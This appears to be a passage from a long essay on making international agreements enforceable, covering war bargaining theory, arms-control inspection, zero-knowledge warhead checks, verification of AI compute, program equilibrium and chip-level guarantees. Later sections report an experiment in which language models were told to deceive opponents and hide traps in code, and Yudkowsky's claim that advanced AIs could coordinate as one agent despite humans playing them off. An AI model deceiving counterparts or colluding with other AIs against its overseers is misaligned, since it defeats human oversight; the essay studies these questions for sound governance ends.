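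Governments have to accept an enforcement scheme before it can bind them. *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* argues that strong penalties for both staying out and cheating could make a broad and deep agreement possible. But Hovi and other Norwegian researchers thought governments were unlikely to adopt them. The UN climate talks work by consensus, so a large emitter that expects to miss its target can keep serious penalties out of the treaty.

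## Private information and the means of proving compliance

A penalty can deter cheating only if the other parties are likely to discover it, and governments hide a great deal from one another. Secrecy can also prevent an agreement from being made, and war is the clearest example. War destroys lives and property that both sides value, so two states that could foresee the outcome of a war would do better to divide what they are fighting over accordingly, without fighting. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) that a settlement both sides prefer to war exists under very broad conditions, which raises the question of why rational leaders fail to reach it.

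### How a secret can rule out a deal

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. Both know that A has a 60% chance of winning a war, that the winner would take the whole territory, and that each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting, whoever won. A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A therefore prefers any share above 0.5 to war, and B prefers any deal that gives A less than 0.7, so the bargaining range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. Its width equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

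Now suppose that A has secretly built a better missile and puts its chance of winning at 85%. It expects 0.75 from war and will accept nothing less. B doesn't know about the missile, still puts A's chance at 60%, and won't concede more than 0.7, so no deal is acceptable to both. If B had known, the two states could have settled on anything between 0.75 and 0.95.

A can't solve this by telling B about the missile. A state without one would gain just as much from claiming to have one, so B has no reason to believe the claim. Showing B the missile would be more convincing, but B's engineers might then work out how to defend against it. If their defence cut A's chance of winning below 65%, B would concede less than 0.75, and A would have done better to keep the missile secret and fight.

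Something like this may have happened before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5. Fearon cites the historian Ian Nish, who wrote that many Russians held the Japanese military in contempt, possibly because the Japanese army had deliberately concealed its strength. The British, who had recently allied with Japan, had a better idea of what the army could do.

States can also end up at war when they agree on who would probably win. Suppose A and B agree that A has a 60% chance of winning, but A doesn't know whether a war would cost B 0.1 or 0.3. A can demand 0.7, which B will accept either way, or 0.9, which B will accept only if its costs are high. If B refuses, they fight and A gets 0.5. A does better on average with the larger demand if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that B's costs are high. B will say its costs are low in either case, so A can't find out by asking.

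In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings because they expected Russia to bluff. Germany's foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written a few days earlier that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Meanwhile the German chancellor hid how strongly he supported Austria's plans, because admitting it would have made Germany look like the aggressor. As a result, Britain may have been slow to warn Germany firmly.

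A state can make its words more believable by doing something a bluffer would find too expensive or risky, such as mobilising troops. But such a signal works because it raises the risk of war, so it may cause the war it was supposed to prevent.

Fearon's argument explains how war is possible between rational states better than it predicts when one will start. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Leaders also make mistakes that sharing private information would not correct. Assadi thinks Germany, Russia and Austria might have avoided the First World War if their leaders had foreseen how large it would become. None of them was hiding this from the others. Better forecasting, or AI assistants that help negotiators think through consequences,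 might do more to prevent such mistakes than better inspection.

### Why a state that complies may refuse inspectors

Arms races present the same puzzle as war. In 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries, and rivals could often have kept the same balance of power with fewer weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that rivals fail to agree on reductions because inspectors who can see enough to confirm that a state is complying may also see enough to help defeat it. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, is incomplete because a state that wants to be believed can let inspectors in.

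Using the earlier numbers, suppose A and B have settled on a share of 0.6 for A, who would get only 0.5 from war. A's inspectors visit B's bases to check for banned weapons and learn where the defences are weak. If this raises A's chance of winning to 75%, war is now worth 0.65 to A, and A would rather attack than keep the agreement. B expects this and refuses the inspectors, even if it has no banned weapons.

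An agreement needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that it tempts the inspecting state to attack or build up its own forces. Suppose inspectors have to see 40% of the relevant sites to deter cheating, and the inspected state would be in danger once they had seen 60%. The two sides can agree on any level in between. If the sites contain so many other secrets that the danger begins at 30%, no level of inspection can deter cheating without endangering the inspected state.

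In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspection revealed nothing except whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of B's cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without an agreement, so it would be no worse off for having tried one. Coe and Vaynman report similar results when both sides can arm. But this reasoning assumes that A could restart its own programme as fast as B, and a state that had closed its laboratories and lost its engineers might not be able to. B could then gain an irreversible lead by cheating, as in the problem described earlier.

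After the Gulf War, UN inspectors looked for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq while the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. The CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could hardly investigate it without learning how to reach him. Iraq obstructed visits to that office and to the presidential palaces. American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, with plans to resume them once sanctions ended.

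Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the United States would not have invaded in 2003. Recordings of Saddam's meetings support their account of Iraq's motives. Their claim about the invasion is less certain, because the US government was already trying to remove Saddam and might have wanted more than proof that he had disarmed.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors. A battleship took years to build and was almost impossible to hide, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Limits on armies and air forces failed. A factory could switch from airliners to bombers, so inspectors would have had to look inside, and Britain refused to let them. In 1933 Britain's navy minister worried that inspectors would reveal the country's military weakness, which he called the "bareness of the cupboard". France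 might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany.

In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union found a way to verify compliance while protecting military secrets when they negotiated a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles. Satellites could easily miss these missiles because they travelled on mobile launchers. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories. They eventually suggested a sensor at a missile plant that would show whether each missile leaving it was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the others. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987. Its inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

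Coe and Vaynman's cases cover almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but the danger of inspection may not explain all of that spending. Stalin, for instance, probably wanted a bomb whatever inspectors could see, and if so, safer inspections would not have helped. Domestic politics matters too. In a later book, Vaynman argues that leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control possible by making rivals less sure what to expect from each other. States that expected deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive inspection.

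### Which technologies inspectors can police

Most weapons use technology that also has civilian uses, but some are much harder to police than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute much of the difference to two features of that technology. One is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors would see.

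They classified 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and compared the classifications with the history of attempts to limit each one.

| | Few specialised uses | Uses throughout the armed forces or economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s. States could rely on satellites or accept inspections. | Warships and combat aircraft. States used their own intelligence or restricted where and when inspectors could go. |
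| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear material. States accepted intrusive inspections. | Cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites. Almost every attempt failed. |

Nuclear inspectors need to examine enrichment plants closely because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But governments can tolerate close inspection, since a visit reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. In the 1960s West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from West German nuclear plants, but they also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that the country was not building a bomb.

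A technology can become easier or harder to police over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles, partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the military missiles sat in underground silos while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known launch centres, so the Americans stopped insisting on inspections. Anti-satellite weapons became harder to police, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. When the superpowers discussed banning these weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said it wasn't a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it.

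This is useful evidence, but Vaynman and Volpe made the classifications themselves, and only five technologies fall into the group with the worst prospects. One of these, biotechnology, is subject to the Biological Weapons Convention, though that treaty has no inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe also acknowledge that a technology's features are only one influence on whether states agree.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join the group of technologies with the worst prospects. The difference between a military and a civilian system may lie deep in the software, and states will resist showing their software to rivals because they will use similar software almost everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments restrict what states do with AI instead of which systems they possess. But other states could then respond only after a violation had done its damage, which may be too late if the violation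 brings a decisive advantage.

### Proving a fact without revealing the details

The sensor at the missile factory revealed the answer to one question and nothing else. A zero-knowledge proof is a more powerful cryptographic version of this idea. It lets one party prove to another that a statement is true without revealing anything more.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, uses marbles to explain how someone can prove a claim without revealing the information behind it. Alice has two cups that hold the same number of marbles, and she wants to convince Bob of this without telling him the number. Suppose each cup holds 60. She privately puts 40 marbles into each of two buckets. Bob chooses which cup she should empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in both buckets. He finds 100 in each, as Alice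 had told him he would, so he learns nothing about how many were in the cups.

If the cups really held 60 and 50, Alice could put 40 marbles in one bucket and 50 in the other, and hope that Bob paired the 60 with the 40 and the 50 with the 50. He would do so half the time. The other half, he would find 110 marbles in one bucket and 90 in the other. Alice would have about a 3% chance of escaping detection in five tests with freshly filled buckets, and about a 0.1% chance in ten.

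A country dismantling its nuclear weapons needs to show inspectors that the object it is about to take apart is a real warhead and not a dummy, without revealing the secret design. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed comparing the object with a reference warhead that the inspectors choose at random from missiles on active duty, where a country would be unlikely to keep dummies.

A beam of neutrons passes through each object and leaves a pattern on a bank of detectors behind it, much as an X-ray leaves an image on film. The pattern would reveal the design, so the host country prepares the detectors beforehand. If it expects 300 counts at one point and 700 at another, it secretly loads 700 counts into the first detector and 300 into the second, so that every detector should finish at 1,000. The inspectors decide which set of detectors goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the other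 object, just as Bob decides how to pair the cups and buckets.

If the objects match, the inspectors see uniform totals with a predictable amount of random noise. If someone has removed or replaced part of the warhead, a different number of neutrons gets through and some totals are wrong. The mismatch may also reveal something about the design, which gives the host another reason to be honest.

The 2014 paper tested the method in computer simulations. Sébastien Philippe and colleagues built a version of it and reported in 2016 that it could distinguish different arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes without recording the arrangements. In 2018 Jayson Vavrek, Brian Henderson and Areg Danagoulian, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a related method, based on a photon beam, to distinguish objects containing uranium from fakes in which lead had replaced the uranium. None of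 these experiments used a real warhead, so they suggest that the physics works but do not show that two suspicious militaries could run the procedure at a weapons plant.

The method also leaves some old problems unsolved. It shows only that two objects are alike, so a dummy would pass if the reference were an identical dummy. It cannot find hidden warheads. Assadi points out that experts from both sides may inspect a device and still miss sabotage.

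Zero-knowledge methods would help most when a state wants to hide how far it is from a limit. Britain in 1933 might have been willing to prove that it had fewer aircraft than a treaty allowed if the proof didn't reveal how many fewer. Someone would still have had to check that the figures in the proof matched the aircraft in the hangars.

Proving that a country could retaliate after a nuclear attack would be even harder. Assadi notes that the United States may be unable to demonstrate this now without making its forces easier to destroy, and hopes that zero-knowledge proofs or similar methods might help. A mathematical proof could perhaps show that a secret file lists enough submarines at sea, but not that the submarines are really there.

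### What states could verify about AI development

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on chips. Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and few companies can make these chips. Inspectors can count chips in a building much more easily than they can judge what software is for.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the AI work a state declares took place as described and followed the rules, and that the state isn't doing undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. The paper describes six largely independent ways to gather evidence, which it calls layers, so that a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat safely.

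| Layer | How it would work | How close it was in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a protected record of what they have run | Some features were common, but not yet secure enough against a determined state |
| Network taps | Devices check whether the data passing between chips fit the declared work | Needed further design and testing |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar instruments help estimate how much computing took place | Needed further research |
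| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Could begin soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Could begin soon |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Already possible |

The layers that depend on people need no new technology, but their effectiveness is uncertain because a government could limit knowledge of a secret project to a small, loyal staff. The technical layers might eventually provide stronger evidence, but Baker and colleagues expected that states could evade them until researchers had made substantial progress.

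Physical inspections can replace some of the missing technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Governments could do this immediately if they were willing. It might one day be possible to estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responds to servers around the world, but most existing chips would first need better protection against tampering.

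Inspectors who know where the chips are still don't know what they are being used for. They could deal with this by accounting for chip time, much as auditors account for money. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its operator can prove how 7 million of them were used, the remaining 200,000 are far too few for a forbidden training run that takes 5 million. But if fifty such data centres each left 200,000 chip-hours unexplained, the total would be 10 million, enough for two forbidden runs. Developers are getting better at spreading training across many sites, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres as well.

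Inspectors could check the declared computing work by re-running a sample of it on computers that both sides trust. No government would want a rival to keep a copy of its best AI model, so the two sides would need a data centre that neither could secretly read from. Scher and Thiergart say that building one would be difficult.

A cruder method would limit communication between chips without inspecting their work. Chips in a large training run have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions mostly receive and send text. Inspectors could let chips communicate freely within groups of, say, 128 but restrict the connections between groups. The chips could still serve users but would be inefficient at joining a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only small changes to existing technology, along with physical access. It would be less useful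 if developers found ways to make models more dangerous without a large initial training run. Scher and Thiergart expect that agreements might eventually have to cover other kinds of computing too.

Cryptographers have also made zero-knowledge proofs for AI models. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove in under 15 minutes that a language model with 13 billion parameters had calculated its output correctly, without revealing the parameters. Such a proof could help a company show that it had used the model it claimed to use, but not that the model was safe. Baker and colleagues likewise warn that even if governments could perfectly verify compliance with a technical rule, the rule might do little to reduce the danger.

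The methods states could use soonest are often the most intrusive, and many of those that would protect their secrets still need work. Scher and Thiergart thought states could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement even at short notice, but only with substantial political will. A government that feared sabotage or theft would have good reason to refuse inspectors, as Britain did.

These proposals answer part of Vaynman and Volpe's objection, because a limit on the number of chips in one place, or on the size of a training run, is easier to police than a limit on military uses of AI. But they would do little to verify compliance with the understanding Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting, that humans should be involved in military decisions. Inspectors cannot tell from a chip count whether an officer thought about a target before approving an attack.

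Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that in July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing the development of automated AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that disputes over access, verification and relative advantage could easily disrupt the talks between the United States and China.

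Chinese and Western researchers are at least working on the problem together. Five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which discusses how the two countries could turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims. It considers approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Oversight presumably means inspectors and whistleblowers, proof means cryptographic methods, and infrastructure includes monitoring equipment in chips or data centres. Shih and colleagues describe the approaches as complementary and say the methods vary in maturity. They call for more research and testing, and for work on how the two countries could develop equipment both would trust.

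### Whether technology favours honesty or deception

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, is among those who have argued that technology could make states and people easier to trust without exposing everything about them. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke, Garfinkel and others argue that much of the conflict between oversight and privacy arises because information comes in bundles. Someone who shows a driving licence to buy a drink proves that they are old enough, but also reveals their address. A method that confirmed only the buyer's age would satisfy the bartender without revealing the address. The warhead experiments apply much the same idea to far more sensitive information.

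If proof became easy and safe, many states might offer it without any treaty. The strongest state would prove its strength to get better deals. Rivals would then assume that any state that stayed silent was weaker, so the next strongest would want to prove its strength too, until only the weakest had a reason to stay silent. Economists have used this argument to explain why firms with good products disclose their quality. But it depends on everyone knowing that proof is safe. Saddam stayed silent partly because he feared for his life, and American officials drew the wrong conclusion from his silence.

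Assadi agrees that future actors may spend a lot on becoming easier to trust, as people already do when they protect their reputations. But these actors will sometimes gain from deceiving others, and technology may help them do that too. Easily made fake documents and recordings could make genuine evidence less convincing. Assadi therefore thinks it is unreasonable to be very confident that transparency will prevail over deception.

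So far, technology seems to have helped most to verify physical facts. Satellites can count missile silos, and air samples revealed illegal CFC-11. Intentions are much harder to verify, but a reliable lie detector could make a large difference. A leader could use one to show that a threat was not a bluff, or that they knew of no secret weapons programme in their government. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection could also make interviews with AI company employees more useful, though governments could abuse it.

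Existing lie detectors are not nearly accurate enough. A polygraph records signs of stress, such as changes in breathing and sweating, which honest people also show. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council imagined testing 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag nearly 1,600 innocent people, so only about one in 200 people flagged would be a spy. A less sensitive test could flag only about 40 innocent people, but it would miss eight of the ten spies. William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed later research in 2019 and found that the council's main conclusions still held.

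Brain scans do not yet detect lies reliably. Giorgio Ganis and colleagues reported in 2011 that a scan identified every liar in a laboratory experiment, but that its accuracy fell to 33% when the participants used simple mental countermeasures. Leaders and spies would have far more training and far more to lose than those participants.

A perfect lie detector would test only what a person believes. In September 1962 the Soviet ambassador to the United States, Anatoly Dobrynin, assured Robert Kennedy that the Soviet Union would not put offensive weapons in Cuba. Moscow had not told him about the missiles already on their way, so he would probably have passed the test. Testing the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would have been more informative. But a government that planned to cheat might refuse to let its leader be tested, and so might an honest government with other secrets to protect.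 A leader who passed could also lose office, or change their mind once breaking the agreement became advantageous.

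## Binding future conduct

Two states that know everything about each other's strength and intentions can still go to war if one is about to become stronger. Fearon modelled this problem, and Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) extended the analysis.

Suppose states A and B dispute an oilfield worth 1 now and 1 again in a later period. A has a 30% chance of winning a war now, but will have an 80% chance later. War costs each side 0.1, and the winner keeps the field from then on. Both states know all of this.

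If B fights now, it has a 70% chance of holding the field in both periods, so it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it waits, A can offer it at most the whole field now, which is worth 1. Later B would expect only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from a war, so A will offer it 0.1 and keep 0.9. B can get at most 1.1 by waiting, so it fights.

| | B's total | A's total |
|---|---|---|
| B fights now | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Peace, with A free to change the terms later | At most 1.1 | At least 0.9 |
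| Peace, with B sure of 70% of the field in both periods | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Both states would do better under the last arrangement than by fighting. A would willingly promise it, but B knows that once A is strong, it can take 0.9 instead of the promised 0.3. In Fearon's account, a declining state like B attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion.

Powell found that large, rapid shifts in power are the dangerous ones, because a state that is still weak can concede only so much in advance. If A's chance of winning rose only to 60%, B could count on 0.3 later, and A could make up the difference by letting B have the whole field now. A rising state may therefore want to limit its own strength. Fearon notes that under the old European balance of power, other states expected a country that gained territory to allow them compensating gains.

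German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing power. Russia might have liked to promise that it would not press Austria too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon claims only that this made Berlin more willing to risk a war, not that it alone caused the war. In 1939 the Soviet Union invaded Finland after Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands that he wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused partly because it expected him to use the islands to demand more.

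Better information can make war more likely. Powell points out that British leaders became less willing to accommodate Hitler in 1939 as they became surer of what he wanted. Ignorance is also a poor explanation for long civil wars, since the fighters usually learn each other's strength within a few years. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A state that expected its rival to build it first would be in B's position. Perfect inspection of the rival's laboratories might only confirm the state's fears, and it would need some assurance about what the rival would do after winning.

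### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies an idealised form of assurance about future conduct. Each player hands its decision to a computer program, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. The simplest useful program shows restraint if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise.

In the earlier two-state table, joint restraint was worth 3 to each state, joint cheating was worth 1, and a state that cheated a restrained rival got 5 while the rival got 0. The program changes the outcome as follows:

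1. A and B both submit the program. Each copy compares the two texts, finds that they match and chooses restraint. Both states get 3.
2. A considers submitting a program that always cheats. B's program would find that the texts differ and would cheat too, so A would get 1.
3. A considers submitting a program that always shows restraint. The texts would still differ and B's program would still cheat, so A would get 0.

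Neither A nor B can do better than 3. They reach joint restraint in a single encounter, without the prospect of future dealings to enforce it. A's choice of program determines what B's program does, whereas in the ordinary game A's choice has no effect on B's.

The rule of cooperating only with identical programs is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an irrelevant change to the text, such as an added comment, is enough to make the programs cheat each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques.

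Barasz and colleagues studied a sturdier program called FairBot, which shows restraint if it can prove that the other program will show restraint towards it. It is not obvious what two FairBots would do, since each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The theorem says that, for any statement P, if a proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P.

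Let P be the statement that both FairBots show restraint. If P had a proof, each FairBot could find a proof that the other would show restraint, and so would show restraint itself, making P true. The proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. Each FairBot finds the proof, and both show restraint. This works even if different people wrote the two programs in different languages. A cheat can't exploit FairBot, provided that the proof system proves only true statements, an assumption that *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes explicit.

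A real computer can't search through proofs of unlimited length. Logicians have shown that the result still holds if the length limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) checks a theory of programs with such a limit in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

Proof is much less practical when the other program is a large neural network, because it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what the network will do. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) therefore prefer programs that run a copy of their opponent to see how it behaves. If two programs simply ran each other, they would never stop, because each simulation would start another.

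*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a little randomness. Suppose a program shows restraint 5% of the time without simulating its opponent, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, A's program simulates B's, which simulates A's, and so on, until one of the simulated programs shows restraint without running another simulation. Every program further up the chain then copies that choice. The chain contains 20 programs on average. Against the copying program, a state whose program always cheats would get 5 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.2, whereas it would get 3 by submitting the copying program too.

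With a third player, the simulation becomes endless again. Each program simulates two opponents, so each run starts an average of 1.9 new ones and the total grows without limit. If a program instead simulates one opponent chosen at random, it may be unable to determine who cheated first and whom to punish. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which set the depth of the simulation for every copy. Without these shared numbers, simulation-based programs can't sustain every agreement that Tennenholtz's programs can.

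Most of this work assumes that the players have full information about one another. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated programs with only partial information, and found that greater transparency allowed more cooperation and made it more likely to spread. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaced readable code with numerical parameters like those of a neural network. It found that selfish learners shift from cheating towards cooperation once each one's behaviour depends strongly enough on the other's parameters.

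These results show what states could achieve if they could bind themselves in public, but not how they could do so. Tennenholtz's players can't change their programs after submitting them, but a government can publish a law that matches its rival's word for word and then repeal it.

### Language models as players

Language models can read and write programs of this kind, so researchers can now test what happens when people or models other than logicians design them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated version of the two-state game and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when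 they scrambled nearly all the names in the code. That is good for 2025, but the question had only two possible answers, and a 12% error rate would be worrying if a treaty depended on the result.

The researchers then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some copies to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. After each ten-round match, each copy could read its opponent's last program and write a new one.

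The deceptive models took some advantage of the cooperative ones but, surprisingly, did not substantially outscore their opponents overall. The researchers also used the scores to simulate a population in which successful types multiply. In the repeated two-state game, a population of cooperators was stable, and so was a population of deceivers. In a more complicated game about collecting coins on a grid, the models that simply maximised their score took over.

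Reading code may explain little of this cooperation. The programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, when the models relied more on what had happened in earlier matches. In the two-state game, the models settled on simple strategies that repay cooperation with cooperation. This looks more like the ordinary repeated dealing that sustains treaties now than like a binding commitment, especially as the models could rewrite their programs after every match. Newer models are probably better both at spotting traps in another program's code and at hiding traps in their own.

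### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. It can hold digital money and pay it out when certain conditions are met. For example, two strangers who want to exchange digital currencies can each pay into a contract that either completes both halves of the trade or returns both payments. Neither has to trust the other or a bank, because the ledger contains all the information the contract needs.

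In the oilfield case, A would gain 0.6 by breaking its promise later, getting 0.9 instead of 0.3. A would keep the promise if it had locked a deposit worth more than 0.6 in a smart contract and was sure to lose it for cheating. The two states would not need to find a bank they both trusted, which is a major difficulty with ordinary deposit schemes. Assadi notes that people now use decentralised escrow mostly for ransomware and other criminal business, but thinks it might one day be robust enough for states.

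But the ledger does not show whose troops are in the oilfield. Someone has to report this to the contract, which will pay out even if the report is false. Programmers call the source of such reports an oracle. In March 2025 the betting site Polymarket let users bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States by the end of the month. Ukraine did not, but the market paid out as if it had. The site's oracle relied on a vote among holders of a digital token, and one holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes.

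A panel of reporters would be harder to corrupt, but bribing a majority could still be profitable. If A had deposited $10 billion and four votes out of seven would release it, A could pay four reporters $2 billion each and come out $2 billion ahead. The reporters could put up deposits too, but then someone would have to judge whether they had reported honestly. Smart contracts therefore settle who holds the money, but not who decides whether a violation has occurred.

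Smart contracts aren't completely binding even on the ledger. In 2016 an attacker used a flaw in an investment fund's contract to take about $50 million worth of the digital currency ether. The contract's code allowed the withdrawal, but most of the network's users agreed to alter the ledger and return the money. This showed that a large enough group could overrule a contract. States with billions at stake might try to organise such a group.

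### Treaty bots and treaty-following AI

Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have suggested that rivals could jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement on their own. A bot in the oilfield might control the pipeline and send 70% of the oil to B whatever A's government ordered. Unlike a smart contract, it could act on the world directly.

This assumes that A and B can build something together without either sabotaging it. Assadi doubts that they can. The winner of a 2015 programming contest showed why by writing code for checking dismantled warheads that seemed sound but would accept an object containing hardly any nuclear material. The bot would also need to withstand A's army at its strongest. B's army would have only a 20% chance of doing that, so the bot would have to be considerably stronger than B's army, and both states would have reason to fear a malfunction.

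The legal scholar Matthijs Maas and others are developing a more modest proposal, in which states would use AI agents that refuse orders to violate a treaty. If a government relied on these agents to run its supply lines or plan its operations, their refusal could make a violation slow and expensive without overpowering anyone, much as a mass refusal by officers would.

The weakness is that the government owns the agents and could retrain them, or keep a second set that obeyed every order. Other states would therefore need to check which agents were in use and how they had been trained. The treaty would also have to be clear enough for an agent to apply. The understanding between the United States and China about human involvement in military decisions is not that clear.

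### Chips that report and chips that restrain

Rules built into AI chips might be harder to remove. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a design in which each AI chip sits in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". This processor could let other states verify claims about the chip's past and future behaviour.

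A guarantee processor that only reports would show, for instance, that a state had used its chips for a larger training run than an agreement allowed. Other states would then have to decide how to respond. A guarantee processor that restrains would prevent the chips from carrying out the run. The difference matters most for technologies that might give a state that cheated a decisive lead.

Chips that limit how they can be used could also help with the oilfield problem. If A's growing strength came from AI, such chips might mean that its chance of winning a war rose to only 60% instead of 80%. B would then have no need to attack. A might agree to use the chips, because it expects only 0.5 if B fights now.

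Rivals would have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could adapt an existing design, develop a new one together and justify every choice to each other, or use duplicate parts. With duplicate parts, each bloc would supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would lock if the two disagreed. The blocs could even put one bloc's tamper-proof enclosure inside the other's. This would raise costs, perhaps only from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

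They would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose taking about one finished device in a thousand for detailed testing. If someone had sabotaged 1,000 devices, the testers would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. That is useful against a state that needs many chips for an illegal training run. But a thief might need only one sabotaged chip to extract a powerful AI model, and the testers would have a one in a thousand chance of catching it. A state could also avoid the system by stockpiling ordinary chips, so the agreement would need a register of chips and data centres, with help from intelligence agencies.

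A state that has a chip in its own building can spend as long as it likes attacking the chip's enclosure. Chips meant to restrain a determined government may therefore only delay it. The delay could still be valuable if tampering disabled the chips or alerted other states in time to respond.

Chips that enforce limits on their use could be more dangerous to their owners than chips that only report it. If the rules can change after installation, whoever controls the changes has power over every data centre that uses the chips. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc might exploit a hidden flaw in the licensing mechanism to restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways. They consider requiring several approvers to agree to new rules. This would protect the parties from each other, but could leave outdated rules in place if the approvers couldn't agree.

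### Whether advanced AIs would coordinate almost perfectly

Some writers think advanced AIs will hardly need such devices. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent", even if people try to play them off against each other. On this view, AIs could rewrite themselves so that they had to keep a promise, and prove it by showing each other their code. If that is right and the AIs act for people who want an agreement, the commitment problem might largely disappear.

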